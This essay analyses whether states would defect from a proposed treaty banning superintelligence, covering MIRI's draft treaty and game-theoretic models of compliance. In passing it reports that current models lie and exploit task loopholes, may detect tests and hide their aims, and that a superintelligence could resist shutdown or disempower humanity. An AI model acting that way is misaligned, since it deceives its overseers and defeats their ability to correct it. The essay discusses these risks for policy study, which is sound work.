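# Would rogue states defect from a treaty banning superintelligence? Threat perception and the incentives to comply

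## What a ban on superintelligence would forbid, and what defecting from it means

A ban on superintelligence is a proposed international agreement under which states would neither build artificial superintelligence (ASI) nor let anyone in their territory build it. Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than humans at all, or virtually all, cognitive tasks. Supporters of a ban think such a system could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The standard objection is that some state will build it anyway. Supporters reply that no government that understood the danger would want to build it, and that other states could deter a government that didn't understand. Whether they are right depends on what a ban would require, how a state might break it, and what each government believes it would gain by breaking it.

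### Why some researchers expect a loss of control

The most detailed design for a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California. It begins with the reasons for fearing the technology. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behavior line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Nobody can reliably read a system's aims from its weights or set those aims by hand. Current models already exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent this. A far more capable system with unintended aims might disempower humanity deliberately, for instance to stop people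 from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. The hardest versions of the problem would probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

Expert estimates of the danger differ so widely that a government could find support for almost any figure. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent in 2023. Scher and colleagues also cite a survey from that year, in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned researchers from top AI conferences. If AI came to outperform people at every task, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, and the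 other 62 percent gave a lower chance.

### The MIRI draft

MIRI published its draft in November 2025. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium on AI systems above a fixed limit of computing power, but the MIRI draft is much fuller, with fifteen articles and a commentary on most of them.

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the monitoring. Scher and colleagues want every state to join because developers outside a pause could catch up. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody held the rest of the world to the same rule, the next developer would probably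 reach the frontier in a couple of years.

The draft's central limit is a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the Technical Body may monitor these runs and order a pause. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models, because the weights of many large models are already public and cannot be recalled. These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would have prohibited it.

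A limit on chips backs up the limit on training. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside declared and monitored sites. On fairly optimistic assumptions, a cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring begins. It would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24, which makes a violation on a small private cluster impractical.

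Neither limit would stay effective for long if researchers kept finding ways to train with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 2.7 × 10^25. The draft therefore also restricts research, which is its most contentious part. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods that spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal. The restrictions might last for decades, since the draft has no expiry date and is meant to stay in force until people know how to build superintelligence safely.

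All these rules deliberately apply well before AI reaches superintelligence. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft, explained why in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), which compared AI development to driving toward a cliff edge in fog. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, but no inspector could apply that test in time. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing. This means a state can defect from the ban even if it sincerely believes that it is only building a better coding assistant.

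Article I contains the general duties. Each party undertakes not to develop superintelligence, to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so, and to avoid activities that materially advance toward it. Each party must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by other parties to prevent such development in states outside the agreement. A party can therefore meet this last duty by not impeding those measures. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) confirms that signatories have no obligation to enforce the prohibition on non-signatories.

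The much better-known Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, includes no thresholds, inspectors or penalties. Its single sentence, reproduced in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed safely and keep control, and until the public firmly supports the step. Signatories range from Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon, and the Future of Life Institute has listed 134,015 signatures. The signatories do not all read the Statement the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The Statement is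 good evidence that many people want a prohibition, but it doesn't help determine whether a state would comply with one.

### Staying out, cheating and leaving

Defection means building toward superintelligence despite the ban. A state could do this without ever joining the treaty, in secret while still a member, or after openly withdrawing. The MIRI draft handles each case differently.

A state that never joins has broken no promise, so the draft relies on making it uncomfortable to stay out. Article VI creates a presumption against selling such a state AI chips or the machines that make them. Article I allows only parties to own or operate AI hardware that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Joining brings access to the technology, much as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows nuclear power to states that forgo nuclear weapons. If a non-party tries to build superintelligence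 anyway, Article XII allows parties to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force. The draft deliberately applies these measures to states that never consented to the rule. Its premise is that a single superintelligence anywhere endangers everyone, so it cannot tolerate even a few holdouts, whereas the NPT has tolerated India, Pakistan and Israel staying out.

Most of the draft's text addresses defection by secret cheating. Article V gives a state 120 days to find its large chip clusters and move them into declared sites. Article VII puts those sites under continuous verification, and Article IX provides for interviews with researchers and for auditors inside high-risk organizations. Article X adds national intelligence, protection and asylum for whistleblowers, and challenge inspections, which require a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours. Whether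 these measures would catch a determined cheat is a technical question about chips, power use and espionage. Scher and colleagues concede that large projects would be much easier to notice than a few researchers working with ordinary hardware.

Article XV lets a state withdraw openly and lawfully if extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country", language that the draft takes from older arms treaties. The conditions are much harsher than in those treaties. The state must give twelve months' notice, and during that year it must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment under supervision. Afterwards it remains exposed to the same sanctions and force as any other outsider. But a government leaving in order to build superintelligence has every reason to keep its chips and not give notice. North Korea left the NPT and continued toward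 a bomb despite United Nations sanctions, a precedent noted in the commentary on Article XV. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

Article VI addresses the same problem in advance by limiting the chips and chipmaking equipment a state could take with it if it left. Parties need the Executive Council's consent to sell chipmaking equipment, even to each other, and the Council may cap annual chip production. These limits are meant to lengthen breakout time, which is how long a state would need to reach superintelligence once it starts breaking the ban. Decommissioning the world's existing AI chips and the supply chain that produces them would lengthen it far more, perhaps to a decade or longer. The drafters decided against that because it would also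 end the ordinary use of AI, and because they think monitoring can be enough.

### Rogue states and great powers

People who doubt that a ban could hold often picture the defector as a "rogue state". American officials used the phrase, which has no legal standing, in the 1990s for countries such as Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea. In the debate over superintelligence it means a state willing to defy a rule that most major powers back, so people who use it are assuming that this backing exists.

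That assumption may be the weaker part of the argument, because the states best placed to build superintelligence are the ones MIRI wants in charge of preventing it. People more naturally ask advocates of a ban about China than about North Korea. Miotti, the head of the campaign group ControlAI, addresses the question about China in his September 2026 article *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He proposes seeking bilateral agreements and deterring development everywhere. A Chinese official has at least as much reason to ask about the United States, where much of the leading work takes place, as an American reader has to ask about China.

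The MIRI draft is weakest in this case. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoided this problem by proposing a council of fifteen members that could approve inspections by majority vote. The later draft dropped that arrangement in favor of one the two leading powers might conceivably sign. Each would instead rely on its own intelligence effort against the other. Article XII permits a party with credible evidence to act first and face the Council's review afterwards, but that permission may be worth very little against a nuclear power.

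A great power with no wish to defy the ban might also defect because it no longer trusts the others to comply. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders who suspect a covert project somewhere and have to weigh that risk against abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Two games

Game theory can help separate defection out of ambition from defection out of mistrust. In a simple model, two states, A and B, each choose whether to comply with the ban or build superintelligence. A *payoff* is a number that represents how good a state considers an outcome. A set of choices is a *Nash equilibrium* if no player would gain by changing only its own choice. If joint compliance is a Nash equilibrium, each state wants to comply as long as it expects the other to. If it is not, something from outside, such as a penalty, has to keep both states in compliance.

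In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each state does better by building superintelligence, whether or not the other builds it. The numbers below are only illustrative, and each cell lists state A's payoff first.

| | B complies | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by building. B faces the same choice, so both build and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both complied. Joint building is the only Nash equilibrium. People who say that somebody will always build superintelligence tend to have a game like this in mind, in which a lone builder wins and the side that complied loses.

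The *stag hunt* is named after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag together, though any of them may be tempted to run off after a hare. The only change to the table is that building alone is now worth 2 instead of 4.

| | B complies | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still prefers to build if B builds, but if B complies, A prefers to comply. Joint restraint and joint building are both Nash equilibria, and which one occurs depends on trust. Let p be the probability A assigns to B complying. Complying is then worth 3p to A on average, and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so A does better by complying when p is above one half. Different payoffs would move this threshold but not remove it, and a state that mistrusts its rival enough will build even though it would prefer that nobody did.

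MIRI's account of the race is much closer to the stag hunt. MIRI calls it a coordination problem, since no one has an interest in building machines that escape control. The commentary on the draft calls the incentives to cheat illusory but says inspections are still necessary, because each side may fear that the other will cheat anyway. In the stag hunt, good evidence that B is complying is enough to make A comply. In the prisoner's dilemma, A learns from the same evidence that it can win by building, and inspections help only if a penalty follows when they find a violation.

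The two tables differ only in the lone builder's payoff, which depends on what a leader believes about the technology. Scher argues for the lower value in his talk. He says that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a misaligned superintelligence, one with aims its makers did not intend, would kill its builder along with everyone else. A leader who expects to keep control of the system would choose the higher value.

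## The argument that a state which understands the danger would not build

Yudkowsky and Soares think that no leader who understood superintelligence could expect to keep control of it. They answer the objection that some states would defect from a ban in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument can be written as the following premises and conclusions.

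1. Premise: Nobody is close to being able to make a superintelligence do what its operators intend, so any state that built one would kill everyone, including its own leaders and their children.
2. Premise: Leaders sometimes gamble and go to war, but they do not pursue their own destruction.
3. Conclusion: A leader who understands the danger has no motive to build.
4. Premise: A superintelligence in any other country would be just as deadly to this leader.
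5. Conclusion: A leader who understands the danger has a motive to join a ban and help enforce it.

Understanding the danger here means accepting that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. A leader who accepts that and wants to live will not build it, so the argument is nearly true by definition. The uncertainty is whether leaders will come to accept the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people who predict defection are picturing a leader who instead sees a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They concede that some state might believe those odds and be reckless enough to take the bet. For such a state, they rely on deterrence by the powers that do see the danger.

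Miotti, of ControlAI, makes a version of the argument that assumes less about the leader. He argues that superintelligence developed anywhere threatens every nation, so no country gains by building it. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour put the condition more carefully in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (2026), where they write that countries' interests align as long as there is "a significant risk" of human extinction, though they do not say how large a risk counts as significant. They expect that only an extreme minority of people, having considered the matter, would risk human extinction to get superintelligence.

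Two British peers have made similar claims. Des Browne, a former defense secretary, wrote in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026), wrote that no nation has an interest in losing control of its military systems, though he granted that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage through superintelligence. They are surely right that nobody wants an uncontrolled superintelligence, but a state might want to attempt a controlled one. Whether the attempt looks worthwhile depends on the odds of success and what the leader stands to win or lose.

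### The break-even risk

A short calculation separates the odds from the stakes. Let q be the leader's estimate of the probability that superintelligence, once built, escapes control and causes a catastrophe. Let W be the leader's gain from building it safely, and D the size of the leader's loss in a catastrophe. W and D measure how much the leader cares about each outcome, not money or lives. Complying with the ban has a value of zero for now.

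A leader who builds gains W with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q. On average, building is therefore worth

(1 − q)W − qD.

Building pays when this is greater than zero, which means that W must be greater than q(W + D). Dividing by W + D gives the break-even risk:

q* = W / (W + D).

The leader does better by building if q is below q*, and by complying if q is above it. Only the ratio of D to W matters.

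| Size of the loss | Break-even risk (q*) |
|---|---|
| D = W | 50% |
| D = 4W | 20% |
| D = 9W | 10% |
| D = 19W | 5% |
| D = 99W | 1% |

At a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, building has a positive expected value only if the harm of a catastrophe (D) is less than 19 times the benefit of success (W). Consider two leaders who both accept that risk. One thinks a catastrophe would be 10 times as bad as success would be good. The expected value of building is then 0.95W − 0.5W, or 0.45W, so this leader builds. The other thinks a catastrophe would be 50 times as bad, which makes the expected value 0.95W − 2.5W, or −1.55W, so this leader complies.

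Yudkowsky and Soares therefore concede more than they have to, since many people would refuse a 5 percent chance of killing their children no matter what they were offered. However, a leader who accepted such a risk would not have to be ignorant or irrational. The leader might know the odds and care more about the possible gain than about the risk.

The formula also shows why Yudkowsky and Soares insist that doom is nearly certain. At a risk of 95 percent, building is worthwhile only if W is more than 19 times D, and very few people want anything 19 times as much as they want to stay alive. Leaders' values hardly matter at those odds, though they matter a great deal at lower risks.

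### What survives at a risk of 10 percent

Many experts who worry about extinction think it is far from certain, and a leader who read their estimates carefully could settle on a 10 percent chance. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance at around 10 percent, and they offer their draft as a response to that level of risk too. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance within thirty years, which *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, 2026) restates as an 80 to 90 percent chance of survival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical median forecast for extinction at about 5 percent, and uses 15 percent in its own model for a wider class of catastrophe that includes permanent loss of control.

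At 10 percent, a leader complies only if D is more than 9 times W. Most heads of government seem likely to meet that condition, because D includes the leader's own life, family and country, while W is limited by how much better life can get for someone who already runs a state. A larger prize may not strengthen the case for building much either. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a system strong enough to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten any state that lost control of it. But nobody has measured the ratio of D to W for any leader. At 10 percent, the argument therefore applies to most leaders rather than all of them, and a single exception could be enough to break a ban.

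Advocates have a good reply to the argument that the expert figures show only a modest danger. Hinton's estimate covers everything that might happen in thirty years, including futures in which nobody builds superintelligence or in which careful developers build it slowly, whereas q is the risk if this particular state builds it, probably in secret and in a hurry. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that developing advanced AI is faster and easier without regard for safety. An expert whose overall estimate is 10 percent could, without contradiction, put the risk from a covert national project at 50 percent.

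The leader of that project may disagree. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, notes that people on each side of a race may expect their own development to be safer than their competitor's. He also warns that someone who doesn't believe in the danger may rush ahead whatever others do, and may not want even a ban that binds everyone.

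The value of complying need not be zero. If complying is worth b, building pays when (1 − q)W − qD is greater than b, and the break-even risk becomes

q* = (W − b) / (W + D).

A ban makes b positive if it brings access to chips and trade, or if it preserves the chance of building superintelligence safely later. If D is 9W and b is half of W, q* falls from 10 percent to 5 percent. Doubts about whether the ban will hold have the opposite effect. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a 10 percent risk of extinction remains even if two rivals both hold back. For a leader who believes this, complying is worth −0.1D, or −0.9W, and q* rises from 10 percent to 19 percent, even though the leader's view of how bad extinction would be hasn't changed.

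Miotti and his colleagues could use the formula to define a "significant" risk as one above q*, but q* varies from leader to leader. A 10 percent risk is significant to a leader whose D is 99 times W, but not to one whose D is 5 times W.

### When the status quo is also fatal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most radical case that an informed person might want to build superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which here is ordinary mortality. Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people alive today, who will all die eventually without some great advance in medicine. He finds that if a safe superintelligence could greatly lengthen and improve their lives, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

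In the formula, Bostrom makes W very large and D fairly small. Suppose a leader cares only about years of life, expects 40 more without superintelligence, and thinks a safe one would add 1,000. These illustrative figures make q* 1,000/1,040, or about 96 percent. This leader could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that catastrophe is very likely and still want to build.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* supports a milder version of the point. In it, risks of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. This complicates an argument that appeals to leaders' fear for their own lives. A leader who cares only about personal survival has less to lose than one who also cares about the country's future, so selfishness could make building more attractive.

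Advocates can reply that Bostrom's reasoning doesn't support rushing. A leader can build now or build later, when the risk may be lower, and the better choice depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Carlsmith explains that in Bostrom's analysis, the choice depends on this rate even if the initial risk is 99 percent. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year (60 million of 8 billion), and Carlsmith sets the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at 0.1 percent. On these figures, another year of delay is worth it if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks reductions of this size would be easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

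The MIRI draft might have to stay in force for decades, however. Carlsmith criticizes advocates who treat restraint as worthwhile even if the risk is 1 percent or less, without asking how fast safety is improving. The harms of delay may eventually outweigh its remaining benefit.

Safety research could therefore weaken a ban. If the risk started at 50 percent and research gradually reduced it to 1 percent, a leader for whom D is 4 times W would want to build once it fell below 20 percent, and one for whom D is 9 times W would want to build once it fell below 10 percent. Both would want to leave long before scientists broadly agreed that building was safe. A state that joined sincerely could defect without any change in its values, because the danger had shrunk. Advocates might answer that the members could agree to lift the ban earlier, but they would still have to agree on a date, and the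 least cautious leader would always prefer an earlier one.

### Building a bomb and using one

Yudkowsky and Soares use North Korea to support their premise that leaders avoid self-destruction. North Korea defied international law to build nuclear weapons, yet it has not used them against its enemies, because its leaders understand that nobody wins a nuclear war. The example shows that a government willing to break a nearly universal rule can still want to survive, but it is also an example of such a government breaking the rule.

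North Korea could do this because building a nuclear weapon and using one are separate acts. A state can keep a bomb in storage for decades, and its enemies may become more cautious just because the bomb exists. Building and using a superintelligence may not be separate in this way. Browne observes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, which cannot improve itself, replicate itself or resist being shut down. A superintelligent system could do all three, so it might act without waiting for anyone to use it. A leader who builds superintelligence only to hold it as a deterrent, as North Korea holds its bombs, has already taken the dangerous step.

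The advocates' best reply is that building superintelligence would have consequences similar to those of starting a nuclear war, which North Korea has never done. This comparison works for a leader who already believes that building superintelligence is fatal. But leaders know what nuclear war would do to them from Hiroshima and Nagasaki and from their adversaries' arsenals. No superintelligence has ever caused such destruction, so their restraint would have to rest on an argument and whatever they can infer from weaker systems.

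The Trinity test of 1945, the first nuclear explosion, is a closer precedent. Beforehand, some scientists worried that the blast might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. As Browne recounts, they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. He contrasts this with superintelligence, where nobody has calculated that the risk is negligible and leading scientists warn that they have no way to control it. But Trinity also shows that well-informed people will run a risk of killing everyone if they think it small enough. The scientists who estimated the danger worked for the project that was building the bomb, and a state that wanted superintelligence would probably rely on its own scientists too.

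A state could also defect without ever deciding to build superintelligence, since the MIRI draft's limits apply much earlier. Miotti and his colleagues admit that a ban would mean slowing down general-purpose AI and giving up economic and military advantages. A government might want those advantages, plan to stop short of superintelligence, and think that each new system adds very little risk. The argument that building would be suicide applies most clearly to the final step. To extend it to earlier steps, advocates have to add that nobody knows which step is the final one. That is a reasonable point, but a leader would have to give up a definite benefit because of a danger that might lie at a later step.

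Another weakness of the premise about self-destruction is that leaders who would never seek their own deaths have often accepted some chance of dying. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this when they mention brinkmanship and war. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war. They also quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

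In both cases, though, fear of a rival motivates the gamble. A leader who expects to lose to the rival by holding back assigns a negative value to complying, which raises q*. Advocates can fairly say that a reliable ban would remove much of this fear, but that would not help with a leader who feared no rival and simply wanted to win.

### Whether informed leaders would agree

The people now building advanced AI are a test of the claim that anyone who understands the danger would refuse to build. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies have kept developing more powerful systems. Wang, who co-wrote the warning about officials and double-digit risks, is now Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2026 he warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence,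 as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. He also said he strongly believes the industry can build technology with a good outcome for humanity, though probably only if it changes course.

Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reply that Wang does not understand how hard control is. Another possible reply is that these companies keep building because their competitors do. According to Hunt, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. This suggests that some builders would stop under a ban that bound everyone. But competition cannot fully explain why people build if, like Wang, they think a good outcome is achievable.

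Informed people can keep disagreeing because no safe experiment would settle the matter. Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether developers would detect a misaligned AI before it took control. Current systems can often detect testing and sometimes adjust their behavior in response. Developers would therefore expect good test results both from a safe system and from a dangerous one that was hiding its aims. A minister who thought control was achievable could point to years of good results, and a skeptical colleague could not prove the minister wrong.

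Advocates can respond that if good test results prove so little, a leader shouldn't trust scientists who promise they can keep control, especially when a mistake would be irreversible. This is a strong reason for caution, but leaders who accept it can still reach different estimates of q. One might raise their estimate from 5 to 15 percent and another from 30 to 60 percent. If D is 5 times W for both, q* is about 17 percent, and only the second would comply.

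Disagreement is especially dangerous because the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone, a problem Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse." If ten states could build superintelligence, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of judging the risk acceptable, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Leaders would share much of the same evidence, so their judgments wouldn't be independent, and fewer than ten states may be able to build it, both of which reduce the danger. Even so, a ban needs all the capable states to agree, which is harder to achieve than agreement among most of them.

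Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, thinks opinions will converge. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2026, summarized in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he argued that the danger seems abstract today because people have to extrapolate to see it. If progress is gradual, leaders will be able to see what existing systems can do, and may come to fear for their families, countries and cultures. Ord thinks the United States and China could then agree not to build superintelligence.

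This is probably the best reason to expect that leaders will come to understand the danger in the sense that Yudkowsky and Soares intend. It depends on the systems becoming frightening before they become uncontrollable. Ord also describes a faster possibility, in which AI that improves itself puts one laboratory many effective years ahead of its competitors and makes racing more tempting. More capable systems would also make the prize more visible. A leader who watched AI transform medicine or warfare might raise both W and q, and it isn't obvious which change would matter more.

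In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute imagines a world in which people commonly understand that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most cognitive work, would absorb power rather than grant it. A leader who believed this would see no gain from building it. W and q* would both be zero, so any risk at all would be enough to deter the leader. This belief doesn't require thinking that extinction is certain, and rulers may find it easier to accept because they have plenty of experience with subordinates who try to take their power.

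### The motive to help enforce

A leader who would never build might still leave enforcement to others. Miotti and his colleagues expect that supporters of a ban would need "an expensive combination of carrots and sticks" to bring in the holdouts. A leader has reason to contribute if the resulting fall in the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by D, is greater than the cost. The United States and China easily meet that condition, because their participation could decide whether enforcement works. A small state might barely change the odds and prefer that others pay. Its leader could be terrified of superintelligence and still do only what the MIRI draft requires, which is to avoid impeding the states that act.

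Even so, the motive to stop others from building is in one respect more robust than the motive to refrain. If another state builds superintelligence, everyone else bears the risk of D without any claim on W. Suppose a leader puts the risk at 10 percent and D is 5 times W. Building at home is worth 0.9W − 0.5W, or 0.4W, so the leader would like to build. If a rival builds instead, the leader faces an expected loss of 0.5W, before counting the harm if the rival succeeds and becomes dominant. This leader would support a ban on everyone else and would break it if the chance arose. If a rival leader weighs the risks in the same way, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both take the danger seriously.

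## When restraint is stable between two rival states

A prisoner's dilemma between two leaders can become a stag hunt if both come to see a greater risk. If D is 5 times W and both raise their estimate of that risk from 10 to 20 percent, the value of building alone falls from 0.4W to −0.2W, and neither wants to build as long as the other holds back.

### The four payoffs

To complete the payoffs, let L be a state's loss if its rival builds superintelligence safely and comes to dominate it. Assume that a state building alone always finishes, that two states building at once are equally likely to finish first, and that only the first system matters. The last two columns of the table give state A's payoffs in units of W when a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W) and a defeat is as bad as winning is good (L = W).

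| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Comply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Comply | (1 − q)W − qD | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Comply | Build | −(1 − q)L − qD | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Build | Build | (1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qD | −0.45 | −1.8 |

At a risk of 5 percent, A does better by building, whether or not B complies. It gets 0.5 instead of 0 if B complies, and −0.45 instead of −1.4 if B builds. B reasons the same way, so both build and get −0.45, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both complied. At 20 percent, A still prefers to build if B builds, because −1.8 is better than −2.6. But if B complies, A complies too, because building would get it −1 instead of 0.

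The switch comes at the break-even risk, q* = W/(W + D), which is 10 percent in this example. L does not appear in that formula because a state cannot lose a race if its rival isn't building. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if a state expects to gain by building while its rival holds back, so people who call it one because defeat would be terrible are looking at the wrong payoff.

L does matter when the risk, q, is very low. If losing the race did a state no harm (L = 0), both states would prefer racing to joint restraint whenever q was below W/(W + 2D), or about 5 percent with these values, so neither would gain from a ban.

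### How sure each state has to be

Above q*, joint restraint is stable, but so is joint building, and A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. As before, let p be the probability that A assigns to B complying. If losing is as bad as winning is good, building improves A's expected position in the race by (1 − q)W whatever B does. If B complies, A goes from no race at all to a win, and if B builds, A goes from certain defeat to an even chance. Building adds to the risk of catastrophe only if B complies, because otherwise B's project already creates that risk. A therefore does better by complying if p × qD is greater than (1 − q)W, which means

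p > (1 − q)W / (qD).

The next table gives this required confidence for D = 9W. The last column gives it for a leader who thinks losing the race would be as bad as a catastrophe.

| Risk of catastrophe (q) | Confidence needed if L = W | Confidence needed if L = 9W |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

If the risk is just above q*, a ban is stable in theory but not in practice. At 11 percent, A would comply only if it was at least 90 percent sure that B would too, which is a lot to expect when the two governments spy on each other. A leader who thought the rival equally likely to comply or cheat would comply only if q was above about 18 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, A would comply even if it thought B was probably cheating.

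The last column shows what fear of defeat does. It doesn't move q*, so it cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it makes trust much harder to reach. In general, A complies if

p > (1 − q)(W + L) / [2qD + (1 − q)(L − W)].

As L grows, the required confidence approaches 100 percent. If the risk of catastrophe were 20 percent, a leader who thought defeat 11 times as bad as a catastrophe (L = 99W) would need to be 98 percent sure that the rival was not building superintelligence. Such a leader would still prefer that nobody built it, but would build it on a slight suspicion that the rival was doing so.

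These figures assume that a race is no more dangerous than a single project. If competition makes developers careless, as Rendall and colleagues expect, a state that joins a race adds to the danger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent with a lone project and 25 percent with a race, with D = 9W and L = W. The confidence A needs that B is holding back then falls from 44 to 26 percent. If the risk in a race were above about 29 percent, A would do better to hold back even if it were certain that B was building. The risk added by racing can therefore matter as much as the technology's initial risk.

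### RAND's models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from RAND, an American policy research organization, models two countries that each choose between a cautious path to AGI and an accelerated one. The first country to reach AGI gets G more than the second. If both countries choose the same path, each has a 50 percent chance of arriving first. A cautious country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both suffer harm c when AGI arrives, which represents misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

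A country that accelerates while its rival stays cautious raises its chance of arriving first by 0.5 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)G > c.

If c is larger, the game is a coordination game with the same two stable outcomes as the stag hunt. Suppose G is 10 and x is 20 percent. Accelerating alone is worth 0.3 × 10, or 3. Both countries accelerate if c is 2. If c is 4, joint caution is stable, but only if each country is at least 75 percent (3 divided by 4) sure that the other will hold back. As in the earlier calculation, the cost deters a country only to the extent that it expects its rival to hold back.

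This model only partly matches a ban. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of the two countries will build AGI, so a country that cooperates gives up speed but still has an even chance of being the one that builds it. Under a ban, it would also give up that chance, at least until the ban ended.

Countries also make this choice again and again. In the repeated version of the model, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and until it does, the countries collect returns from ordinary progress in AI. If each country commits to one path from the start, joint caution is stable when

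[a / (1 − a)] × [(0.5 − x)G − c] < R − T,

where a is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, R is a country's return per round when both are cautious, and T is its return per round when it alone accelerates. With c at 2, the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, but caution can still hold if it pays well enough along the way. R has to exceed T by only 0.11 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round. If the chance is 50 percent, R has to exceed T by 1, so restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI comes closer.

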